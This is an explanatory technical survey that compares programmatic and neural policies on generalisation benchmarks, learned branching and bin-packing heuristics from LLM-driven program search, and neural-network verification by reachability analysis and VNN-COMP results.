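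In Inala and colleagues' parking task, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. It alternates between two modes, driving forwards and to the left until it gets close to the car in front, then backwards and to the right until it gets close to the car behind. Once it can get out, a further mode straightens it up. A tighter space needs more repetitions, but the policy stays the same. They call this "inductive generalization".

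State machines are hard to learn because they combine discrete structure with continuous constants. Inala and colleagues therefore trained them to imitate a teacher, which is a simple sequence of actions without loops. The teacher adapts as the student learns, so that it doesn't demonstrate anything a state machine can't copy. They reported that the resulting policies worked in new environments where conventional neural policies failed. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) accepts that state machines extrapolate to longer tasks, but argues that they struggle to scale to diverse and complex behaviour.

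*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents LEAPS, a system that searches for programs in a language with `while`, `repeat` and `if`. LEAPS first generates 50,000 random programs and uses them to train one network to encode programs as lists of numbers and another to decode them. Extra training objectives give programs that behave alike similar lists. To solve a task, LEAPS samples many lists, decodes them, runs the resulting programs, and shifts its sampling towards the lists whose programs earned the highest reward.

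The tasks come from Karel, a grid world in which an agent moves among walls and picks up or puts down markers. In StairClimber, for example, the agent climbs a staircase until it reaches a marker. In outline, a program for this can be as short as:

```
while there is no marker here:
    turn left; move; turn right; move
```

Trivedi and colleagues found programs for StairClimber on a 12 × 12 grid and for Maze on an 8 × 8 grid, then ran them on 100 × 100 grids. Neither program contains the size of the grid. The programs scored a perfect 1.00 on both tasks. A recurrent network that received the same observations scored 0.00 on StairClimber and 0.04 on Maze, and a network that saw the whole grid scored 0.00 on both.

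The last of these comparisons did not test extrapolation. The network that saw the whole grid needed a larger input for the larger grid, so Trivedi and colleagues retrained it from scratch at that size. Its scores of zero show that it failed to learn at that size. The recurrent network scored only 0.13 even on the small staircase, so the only clear failure to extrapolate is its drop from 1.00 to 0.04 on Maze.

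Another baseline, a decision tree distilled from a network, scored 0.00 and 0.10 on the large grids. The tree was also a program, though one without loops, so being a program was clearly not enough to extrapolate.

### Was it the program or the way the car drove?

Rajabpour and colleagues revisited the racing, Karel and parking experiments and asked whether the networks had done worse for reasons unrelated to their form. In the 2018 racing experiments, the NDPS programs finished laps on all four unseen tracks, while the networks crashed on every one. The networks had also driven faster on their training tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that this speed caused the crashes, since a car that never has to slow down in training is unlikely to get around a sharper bend on another track.

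To test this, they trained the slower networks described earlier. These used the same algorithm and sensors as the original networks but had half the usual reward for speed, which meant changing only b in this formula:

```
reward = b * V * cos(angle) - |V * sin(angle)| - V * |offset|
```

V is the car's forward speed, the angle is between the car and the track, and the offset is the distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is V × (b − |offset|). With the original b = 1, driving faster increases the reward only while the offset is below 1. With b = 0.5, that limit drops to 0.5, so a car that cannot stay near the middle at high speed does better to slow down.

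With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track, G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg. Rajabpour and colleagues then tested the successful networks on the unseen tracks. The table gives lap times and, for the cautious networks, the share that finished.

| Training track | Unseen track | NDPS program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward |
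|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| G-Track-1 | E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

So a network can drive on unseen tracks, and the original results do not show that this requires programs. The programs are still more dependable in this table. All three NDPS programs for each track generalised, whereas about a third of all the networks trained on G-Track-1 both learned that track and finished G-Track-2. An engineer could discard the networks that fail in training, but some of the rest would still crash on other tracks. The 100% figures are based on only four networks.

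Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also stop generalising if their search were better at maximising the reward. The PROPEL experiments of 2019 provide a partial test. Verma and colleagues report that the PID programs generalised best to unseen tracks, followed by the decision trees and then the networks. The trees were much faster than the PID programs on the training tracks, so their weaker generalisation fits the conjecture. But the trees were roughly as fast as the networks and still generalised better, so speed can't be the whole explanation. Verma and colleagues thought that PROPEL's generalisation left "much room for improvement".

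### A small network with a narrow view

In Karel, the network that received the whole grid had far more information than any LEAPS program, which can only check a few conditions, such as whether the cell ahead is clear. Rajabpour and colleagues replaced it with a simple network without memory, which received the same few observations as the programs, plus its previous action.

The extra input matters on the staircase, where an agent can observe the same thing going up as going down. A network without memory couldn't tell the two apart from its current observations alone, but its last action provides a clue. The table gives average scores on the small training grids and then on the 100 × 100 grids.

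| Task | LEAPS program | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

The small network extrapolated perfectly on four of the five tasks, while the programs did so on two. Harvester, in which the agent has to collect a marker from every cell, was the only task where neither did. The network's scores are averages over 30 training runs, compared with five for LEAPS.

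This is less surprising given how few different inputs the network can receive. Karel has five yes-or-no observations and five actions, so after the first step there are at most 2⁵ × 5 = 160 possible inputs. A larger grid has more cells but produces hardly any inputs that the network hasn't already received. In a maze, for example, the network can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works at any size. Similarly, an agent that reads a sum one cell at a time receives the same kinds of input whether the sum is long or short.

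But fewer inputs alone were not enough. Trivedi and colleagues' recurrent network had the same observations and could in principle have stored the last action in its memory, but it often failed even on the small grids. Rajabpour and colleagues think simpler networks are easier to train, though they changed both the inputs and the type of network, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

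Advocates of programs can reply that the network succeeded because it used those five observations from the programming language. People chose them for Karel programs, and choosing them was a large part of solving the tasks. That is a good argument for designing a language carefully, but it doesn't give programs a lasting advantage, since anyone can give a network the same observations.

### Parking in a tighter space

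The state machines look best on the parking task, although neither kind of policy did well. The parked cars were 12.0 to 13.5 units apart in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and ran each from 100 starting positions.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training distances | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter spaces | 16% | 18% |
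| Policies that never failed, training distances | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that never failed, tighter spaces | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

Average success in the tighter spaces was almost the same for both. It fell by 68 percentage points for the networks and only 10 for the state machines, but the state machines started much lower. The bottom two rows are more favourable to the state machines. The two that never failed in training also never failed in the test, while all six networks that never failed in training did fail in the test. This matters more than the average if an engineer can train many policies and keep the best, but it is based on only two state machines.

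Rajabpour and colleagues later revised their paper as *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (ICML 2026). The revised paper concludes more strongly that, with a few changes to training, such as fewer inputs and cautious rewards, networks can match or exceed the extrapolation of programs on all three benchmarks. It also argues that a network can extrapolate only if its space of possible policies contains one that generalises. For a network without memory, adding the last action helps to meet that condition on the staircase. Training must also find the policy. A recurrent network could represent the parking state machine, but Rajabpour and colleagues found no neural policy that reliably generalised on that task.

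### A maze that needs a memory

If the usual benchmarks favour neither side, programs may have a clearer advantage on tasks that need data structures which networks struggle to learn. Rajabpour and colleagues proposed such a task, SparseMaze. According to the project page of *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, SparseMaze has wider corridors than the Karel maze, so following a wall no longer works. An agent that sees only nearby cells has to remember where it has been to find the shortest path.

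One study compared a recurrent network, trained with reinforcement learning on 20 × 20 mazes, with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes Python programs and improves on the best ones. After 21 rounds, FunSearch had found breadth-first search, which scored 1.00 on both the original mazes and 100 × 100 mazes. The network scored 0.09 and 0.11, respectively.

The comparison between the program and the network is uneven. Breadth-first search keeps a queue of cells to explore, and the next cell can be on the other side of the maze. Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge that the program therefore assumes the agent can "jump around". An agent that has to walk would spend many steps going back and forth. FunSearch also relied on a language model whose training code very probably included this textbook algorithm, while the network started with no such knowledge. The network failed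 even on the small mazes, so the experiment shows a difference in learning more than in extrapolation.

The other experiments also suggest that networks may be able to learn such algorithms. The discrete network of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova runs breadth-first search perfectly on 1,600 nodes, although it doesn't need a queue, because every node stores its own state and all nodes update together. The recurrent networks of Papazov and colleagues use the grid as their memory. Both approaches had far more guidance than a reward at the end of a maze. A fairer version of SparseMaze would give the network and the program the same moves, the same external memory and the same examples of how to use it.

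Newer benchmarks may remove the advantage that programs get from a language designed for one task. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) introduces 14 games that share one policy language, and uses them to compare a coding agent with exhaustive program search. But both methods produce programs, so the comparison cannot show whether a network with the same inputs would extrapolate as well.

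## Do readable rules help solve combinatorial optimisation problems?

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best of a very large number of combinations, such as which warehouses to open or which bids to accept in an auction. A bad rule is less dangerous here than in driving a car. An exact solver, which proves that its answer is optimal, reaches the same best value whichever part of the search it does first, so a bad rule wastes time but cannot make the answer wrong. However, the solver may apply the rule thousands of times, so the rule must be quick to compute as well as good.

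### Branch and bound on a small problem

Exact solvers mostly work on integer programmes, where "programme" has its older meaning of a plan. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Branching on Exact Combinatorial Optimization Solver*, use a tiny example, which is equivalent to this:

```
maximise    x1 + 2*x2
subject to  x1 + x2 <= 2.5
            x2 - x1 <= 2
            x1 and x2 are whole numbers, 0 or more
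```

The standard method, branch and bound, takes four steps here:

1. Drop the whole-number requirement. The easier problem that remains is the relaxation. Its best point is x1 = 0.25, x2 = 2.25, with a value of 4.75, so no whole-number solution can be worth more than that.
2. Pick a variable with a fractional value, say x1, and split the problem into one subproblem with x1 ≤ 0 and another with x1 ≥ 1.
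3. Solve both relaxations. The first gives x1 = 0, x2 = 2, a whole-number solution worth 4. The second gives x1 = 1, x2 = 1.5, also worth 4.
4. Prune every subproblem whose relaxation is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. The second subproblem cannot beat 4, so 4 is the maximum.

The original problem and its subproblems are the nodes of a search tree, which has three nodes here. If the solver had split x2 first, it would have needed five nodes. The side with x2 ≥ 3 has no solution, and the side with x2 ≤ 2 gives x1 = 0.5, so the solver would still have to split x1. The order in which the solver explores nodes matters too, because exploring everything under x1 ≥ 1 before opening x1 ≤ 0 would take at least seven nodes.

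A learned rule can choose which variable to split (branching) or which node to open next (node selection). Learned branching rules usually imitate strong branching, which tries both halves of every possible split and picks the variable that tightens the bound most. Gasse, Chételat and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that it consistently gives the smallest trees. Strong branching can still choose badly. In the example, it picks x2 because it counts a subproblem with no solution as a very large gain.

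Strong branching is also slow, since it solves two relaxations for every candidate. On small set-covering problems, Kuang and colleagues found that it needed only 55 nodes but took 97 seconds, while a learned formula needed 305 nodes but took 7 seconds. By default, the open-source solver SCIP uses strong branching early on and then switches to pseudocosts, which are averages of how much the bound moved when the solver previously split the same variable.

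### A network, a formula and a program

Gasse and colleagues trained a graph network to imitate strong branching. The network represents each problem as a graph with a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. It passes information from the variables to the constraints and back, then gives each fractional variable a probability of being chosen for branching. Like other graph networks, it works on problems of any size.

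Symb4CO, the method of Kuang and colleagues, replaces the network with a formula over 91 measurements of each candidate variable. A recurrent network writes formulas one symbol at a time. Its reward is the share of recorded decisions on which the formula picks a variable that strong branching ranks first, and it learns only from the best formulas in each batch. At the end, the ten most accurate formulas run inside the solver on validation problems, and the best performer wins. For finding the largest set of unconnected nodes in a graph (the maximum independent set), the result was:

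`score = -s23 + 7*s36 - s52 + 5*s56 + s71`

On small auction problems, a Symb4CO formula took 0.04 milliseconds per decision, while the graph network took 5.26 milliseconds on a CPU and 1.74 on a GPU. The formula needed only ten training problems, compared with 10,000 for the networks. When each method was trained on a single problem, the formula solved medium-sized auctions in 18 seconds on average. The graph network took 93 seconds, and a plain network that used the same 91 measurements as the formula took 1,293. These results with little training data are good evidence that a restricted language can act as a regulariser.

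Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Branch*, had a language model write the scoring program. The program may use at most ten of the 91 measurements and leaves its constants open. Bayesian optimisation then tries 50 settings of the constants on four training problems, looking for the smallest search trees. The finished program runs on all eight training problems, and its score goes into a database from which the language model draws examples for its next attempt. After 200 rounds, the program for independent sets was, with rounded constants:

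```
score = 1.08 * objective coefficient
      + 0.24 * reduced cost
      + 1.22 * 4*f*(1 - f)
      + 0.95 * number of constraints containing the variable
```

Here f is the fractional part of the variable's value. Hou and colleagues point out that such programs have meaningful names and comments, and this one is easier to follow than the formula above. But the names and comments can mislead. The reduced-cost term has no effect, because every fractional variable lies strictly between its limits and so has a reduced cost of zero. According to its comment, the third term favours variables with fractional parts near 0.5, but the method first rescales each measurement across the candidates at a node. If the rescaling maps the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1, then among candidates with fractional parts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, this term favours 0.3 and adds nothing to the score of 0.5.

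The table shows how the rules performed on problems larger than those used in training. Each entry gives the average time in seconds, followed by the average number of nodes.

| Rule | Set covering | Auctions | Facility location | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 53.8 / 2,474 | 21.6 / 1,408 | 181.5 / 148 | 146.8 / 5,552 |
| Graph network, processor | 75.4 / 2,081 | 17.8 / 1,294 | 139.9 / 343 | 118.6 / 4,864 |
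| Graph network, graphics chip | 34.4 / 2,081 | 12.9 / 1,294 | 120.7 / 343 | 110.9 / 4,864 |
| Plain network, 91 measurements | 46.3 / 3,134 | 15.9 / 1,915 | 122.6 / 336 | 156.8 / 7,662 |
| Symb4CO formula | 45.5 / 2,995 | 15.1 / 1,844 | 142.3 / 372 | 521.4 / 22,345 |
| LLM4Branch program | 37.6 / 2,725 | 13.1 / 1,648 | 117.9 / 353 | 62.5 / 3,276 |

The LLM4Branch program was the fastest rule on a CPU in every column, and on two of the four problems it was also faster than the graph network running on a GPU. On set covering, the graph network built the smallest search trees but was the slowest rule on a CPU because each decision took so long to compute.

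The results were more mixed on the largest problems. The LLM4Branch program solved 39 of 80 independent-set problems within an hour, compared with 27 for SCIP's default. On auction problems, the default was faster, taking 222 seconds compared with the program's 245.

### What does the program form contribute?

The plain network is a useful control because it has the same inputs as the program. But it was trained to imitate strong branching, whereas Hou and colleagues tuned the program to produce small trees. So they also evolved a version of the program only to imitate strong branching. The table compares all three on problems of the same size as those used in training.

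| Rule | Goal in training | Set covering | Independent set | Agreement with strong branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | imitate | 3.45 s, 164 nodes | 16.56 s, 618 nodes | 55% and 38% |
| Program | imitate | 3.88 s, 203 nodes | 45.21 s, 1,919 nodes | 54% and 39% |
| Program | small trees | 3.21 s, 166 nodes | 10.91 s, 454 nodes | 50% and 25% |

The improvement came from measuring what happens in the solver. When the program and the network had the same goal, the program was slower on both problems, so using a program did not by itself produce better decisions. The improved program agreed with strong branching on only a quarter of its decisions for independent sets.

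The program's form may still matter indirectly, because it makes this kind of tuning practical. Fifty trials can adjust a handful of constants, but the standard network for these measurements has three layers of 256 units and about 155,000 weights. Reinforcement learning can still train a network on feedback from the solver, and Hou and colleagues included one such network, SORREL. On medium-sized independent-set problems, SORREL took 100 seconds even with a graphics chip, while the program took 62. On the largest auctions, SORREL was faster, taking 204 seconds to the program's 245.

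A much smaller network would be a fairer comparison. Kuang and colleagues found that a network with one hidden layer of 16 units imitated strong branching about as well as the standard network did. With ten inputs, such a network has fewer than 200 weights and might be small enough to tune in the solver, but these papers did not include this experiment. Training on only a few problems can also take a lot of computation, since 200 rounds of 50 trials on four problems can add up to 40,000 solver runs.

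### Later tests and other problems

*BiFE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same rules with its own method, which uses imitation to screen programs and runs only the promising ones in the solver. On problems of the training size, LLM4Branch and Symb4CO finished within 7% of each other on all four tasks, and both beat SCIP's default. The results were less favourable on larger problems, where SCIP's default was slightly faster on set covering than every learned rule, including the graph network on a graphics chip.

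In its original paper, Symb4CO solved larger independent-set problems faster than SCIP's default, taking 139 seconds against 178. Hou and colleagues instead found it slower, at 521 seconds against 147, as did Zhang and colleagues, at 177 against 116. *Towards General Algorithm Discovery for Combinatorial Optimization* describes a successor, GS4CO, that learns its formulas from the graph instead of the fixed measurements. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GS4CO was faster than Symb4CO on larger auctions and set-covering problems but slower on independent sets, where it took 452 seconds.

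The same tests also support the conclusion about imitation. Two other systems, EoH and ReEvo, evolved programs and judged them only by how well they imitated strong branching. On the larger independent-set problems, EoH's program took 588 seconds, while the program that Zhang and colleagues had checked in the solver took 89. On the larger auctions, ReEvo's program took 447 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues' took 12.

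A rule that works on one kind of problem may not help on another. Hou and colleagues tested each of their four programs on the other three tasks. The transferred programs beat SCIP's default in six of the 12 cases, but never on facility location. Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on a problem about switching power lines, training each one afresh. LLM4Branch took 786 seconds, compared with 321 for SCIP's default, 306 for the new method and 211 for the graph network on a graphics chip. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are specific to one benchmark and that a new kind of problem requires a new search.

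### Choosing the next node

*Deep Symbolic Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the Symb4CO approach to node selection. Its method, Dso4NS, learns a formula that compares two open nodes. The method imitates an expert that knows the solution in advance and always chooses the node containing it.

The formulas took about 0.1 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.5 to 3.4 for a graph network on a GPU, but this saved little total time. On network-flow problems of the training size, the formula took 3.81 seconds and the graph network 3.96. The expert took 3.43, so there was little room for improvement. On the largest facility-location problems, the formula took 177 seconds, the graph network 186, and SCIP's standard estimate rule 289. On the largest set-covering problems, opening the deepest node first was faster than any learned rule.

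Reading the formulas revealed an asymmetry in one of them, `x19 - x39 + 0.2`, where x19 and x39 are the same measurement of the two nodes. The constant favours one node merely because of its place in the comparison, so swapping the two can change the choice. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new formulas that score each node separately. With a single training problem, this cut the time on small facility-location problems from 45.1 to 43.7 seconds. With 1,000 training problems, however, the symmetric version was slower on the larger sizes.

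### FunSearch: evolving code against a score

Some rules are used outside exact solvers. In online bin packing, the aim is to pack items into as few bins as possible. Items arrive one at a time, and each must go immediately and permanently into a bin with enough room. A common rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that can take it.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) uses FunSearch, the system that later found breadth-first search for SparseMaze, to look for better rules. A person writes a function that scores solutions and a skeleton that does the routine work, so only the function that ranks the bins has to evolve. FunSearch shows a language model two earlier versions of this function, sorted by score, and the model writes a new one. FunSearch runs the new version, discards it if it fails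 and otherwise stores it with its score. It keeps the programs varied by dividing them into separate populations, called islands. It periodically empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. The published results took about a million samples from the language model.

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, measured the percentage of bins each rule used above a theoretical minimum. FunSearch's rules did well on the kinds of problem it had trained on. With item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, the excess was 5.30% on the smallest problems, compared with 5.81% for best fit, and 2.47% on the largest, compared with 4.94%. With 5,000 items whose sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve, a different FunSearch rule had an excess of 0.69%, compared with 4.14% for best fit.

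Other systems now use the same loop. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from 2025, pairs language models with automatic evaluators, and its uses include job scheduling. Hou and colleagues built LLM4Branch on OpenEvolve, an open-source agent of this type, and took their method for managing islands from AlphaEvolve.

### Do the evolved rules work elsewhere?

Sim and colleagues then ran five evolved rules and five hand-made ones on 6,064 problems from 12 data sets. Best fit came first overall and had the lowest excess on ten of the 12 sets. The FunSearch rule for evenly spread sizes came second, while the one for Weibull sizes came last on every set, with an overall excess almost 20 times that of best fit. Retuning the constants on the original kinds of problem changed the overall excess by 2.5% or less, so the poor results came more from the rules' structure than from their constants.

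Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out why the rules succeed where they do. The rule for evenly spread item sizes is a list of eleven cases, several of which never matter. In effect, it puts an item into a bin only if that leaves at most 7 units free or, when no bin allows that, more than 21.

Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and two open bins have 65 and 80 units left. Best fit uses the first and leaves 15 units, which is too little for any later item because every item is at least 20 units. The evolved rule uses the second and leaves 30, which is still usable. This helps only when many more items are coming, and best fit does better with fewer than 90 items.

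The Weibull rule is much harder to understand, although it is only a few lines long. One line subtracts the score of the preceding bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez could work out the rule's behaviour only by running experiments, as they would have done with a black box. Roughly, it takes a perfect fit if there is one, and otherwise avoids leaving less than about 20 units free, a threshold that doesn't appear in the code.

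They then wrote the shared idea as a rule with two constants:

```
if some bin would have at most a units left:  use the tightest fit
else if some bin would have at least b left:  use the first such bin
else:                                         open a new bin
```

With a = 5 and b = 24, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's rule on the evenly spread sizes. A variant that prefers emptier bins beat the Weibull rule by 0.12%. Tuning took minutes on a laptop, whereas Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment.

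Some of these objections have good answers. Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be, since Hou and colleagues paid about $0.20 for the language model in a typical run, although the solver runs took six to ten hours. Specialisation is often deliberate. Gasse and colleagues mention production planning, where a company solves similar problems every day, and a rule that fits those problems is useful even if it fails elsewhere. Herrmann and Pallez's rule is specialised too, because they chose a and b separately for each distribution. But an engineer needs a warning when the problems change, and neither the evolved code nor its score on the old problems provides one.

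The best evidence that FunSearch's readable programs are useful comes from pure mathematics. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for large cap sets, collections of points on a grid with no three in a line. Reading the code of one program for a related problem, they noticed that it handled 12 coordinates in four groups of three. Rotating the three coordinates within any group left the program's solution unchanged. That symmetry, which a list of points would have hidden, helped them find much larger constructions.

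Herrmann and Pallez also accept that knowing that something better than best fit existed may have helped them. They found their simpler rule by studying FunSearch's output, which is roughly how its creators had hoped people would use it.

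## What can reachability analysis prove about an ordinary network?

A bad controller can crash a drone. Reachability analysis can sometimes rule out such failures in an ordinary trained network by computing a set that contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs. Keeping this set small is difficult, but if it is too large, it may include forbidden outputs that the network never produces, and the analysis then can't rule them out.

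### Following a set through a network

Take f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), the step from the first worked example with its threshold at 1. f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 as x goes from 1 to 2. Suppose the specification is that f never exceeds 1.2.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit:

```
relu(x)      is between 0 and 2
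relu(x - 1)  is between 0 and 1
f            is between 0 - 1 = -1 and 2 - 0 = 2
```

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the specification, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both terms using the same x. For f to equal 2, x would have to be 2 in the first term and at most 1 in the second.

Splitting the inputs at x = 1 and keeping each term as an expression in x gives the true range, 0 to 1. Between 0 and 1, the second unit is off, so f = x. Between 1 and 2, both units are on, so f = x − (x − 1) = 1. Splitting alone isn't enough, because plain intervals would still allow values from 0 to 2 on the second half.

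Large networks have too many such switching points to split at all of them, so verifiers first try to keep linear expressions without splitting. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that range from −1 to 1. Here x = 1 + e1. The first unit is always on, so its output is also 1 + e1. The second unit may be on or off, so the zonotope approximates its output and adds a new term, e2, to cover the error:

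```
relu(x - 1) = 0.25 + 0.5*e1 + 0.25*e2
f           = (1 + e1) - (0.25 + 0.5*e1 + 0.25*e2)
            = 0.75 + 0.5*e1 - 0.25*e2
```

Part of e1 cancels, and the bounds shrink to 0 and 1.5.

Linear bound propagation, best known from CROWN, instead bounds each uncertain unit between two straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, relu(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least a·z, for any slope a from 0 to 1. This gives f ≤ x − a(x − 1). The upper bound is 2 with a = 0 and 1 with a = 1. The lower bound is x − x/2, which is never negative. A refined version, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing one layer at a time, until the bound is a linear function of the inputs.

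CROWN gets this example exactly right because only one unit is uncertain. If x can also be negative, both are, and every method overestimates the range:

| Method | Bounds on f for x from 0 to 2 | Bounds on f for x from −1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | −1 to 2 |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1.5 | −0.67 to 1.67 |
| CROWN with the best slopes | 0 to 1 | −0.33 to 1.33 |
| True range | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

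Branch and bound, the method that integer-programming solvers use, can close the remaining gap. The verifier picks a unit that could be either off or on and bounds each case separately. Splitting the first unit is enough here, because f is 0 when the unit is off (x is negative), and CROWN already gives the exact range when it is on (x is between 0 and 2). The verifier stops working on a case as soon as its bounds meet the specification. For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges can work better than splitting the units.

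### Sound, complete or neither

Intervals, zonotopes and CROWN are sound, because their bounds always contain the true outputs, but they are not complete. For example, an upper bound of 1.33 doesn't settle whether f ever exceeds 1.2. Adding branch and bound on the units makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Once every uncertain unit has been split, each case is a linear problem that standard methods can solve.

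Other complete methods compute the linear pieces directly. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) divides a two-dimensional slice of a network's inputs into regions, with one exact linear formula for each. Its small example has four ReLU units, which allow 16 on-off combinations, but the slice has only six regions. The paper also maps the advice of a network for avoiding aircraft collisions. The map shows a band of positions behind and to the left of the aircraft where, if an intruder is there, the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

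Some tools are not sound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and treats the range it finds as complete. It can find real violations, but when it finds none, its conclusion that the network is safe is only an informed guess.

### Why the problem is hard

With n uncertain units, branch and bound may have to examine 2ⁿ cases. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that could verify every such network quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems quickly, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for any of them.

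One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". A network can represent the question with units like these, where 1 means true and 0 means false:

```
failed  = relu(1 - a - b - (1 - c))   # 1 if the clause fails, 0 if it holds
between = relu(a) - relu(2*a - 1)     # 0 if a is 0 or 1, positive in between
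```

Suppose the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and the network adds up the first quantity over all clauses and the second over all variables. Both sums can be zero for the same input only if some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always tell quickly whether both sums can be zero would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Finding a violation is NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete, like the question about sufficient reasons for a ReLU network's decision.

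Many practical problems are much easier than the worst case because many units are always on or always off for the inputs in question, and good bounds eliminate most of the remaining combinations early. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have 300 ReLU units each, which gives about 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. When researchers first checked these networks, each property took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds per task (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

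The same tasks show how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The three best tools proved all 139.

### What verifiers solve in competition

Most VNN-COMP tasks concern local robustness. A typical task is to determine whether altering each pixel of a particular image by at most 1/255 can change the network's answer. A proof covers infinitely many altered images, but they are all close to one original, so it doesn't show that the network classifies other images correctly.

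*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics chips, came first. It solved 2,575 tasks in the main track, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the best tools were converging on the winner's combination of methods.

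The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 94% of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. That figure is somewhat flattering, because almost a third of the tasks came from one benchmark of small text classifiers, all of which it solved. Results on other benchmarks varied widely:

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Violations found by α,β-CROWN |
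|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

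Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times the size of the transformers, yet the tool solved every VGG-16 task and only 62% of the transformer tasks. Some VGG-16 tasks allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer tasks let every pixel change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The shares of tasks solved aren't typical of everyday images, because the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed images that basic CROWN-style bounds could already handle.

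Such benchmarks can also fail to expose unsound tools. ACT finished tenth overall but solved all 200 transformer tasks. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images for which an attack succeeded, so a faulty tool that reported every network as safe would score almost as well. This benchmark therefore cannot show whether ACT's result is sound. SoundnessBench was designed to test soundness and includes violations that are hard to find with ordinary attacks, but ACT was not entered in it.

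Vibecheck came second, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent. It solved 92% of the main-track tasks, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it.

### When the network controls something

A controller's outputs affect its later inputs, so checking a single decision is not enough. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the network's commands for that set, and then bounds where the physical system can go before the next command. The next step starts from the resulting set, so any overestimate carries over.

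Suppose a controller observes an error x, outputs u = −x/2, and the new error is x + u. The error halves at every step. But if x is between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, and the new error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the true error is below 0.001, while the computed bound has grown to about 58. Keeping u as a linear expression in x solves this case, because x − x/2 is x/2. With a nonlinear network and nonlinear physics, some approximation error remains at each step and can grow in the same way.

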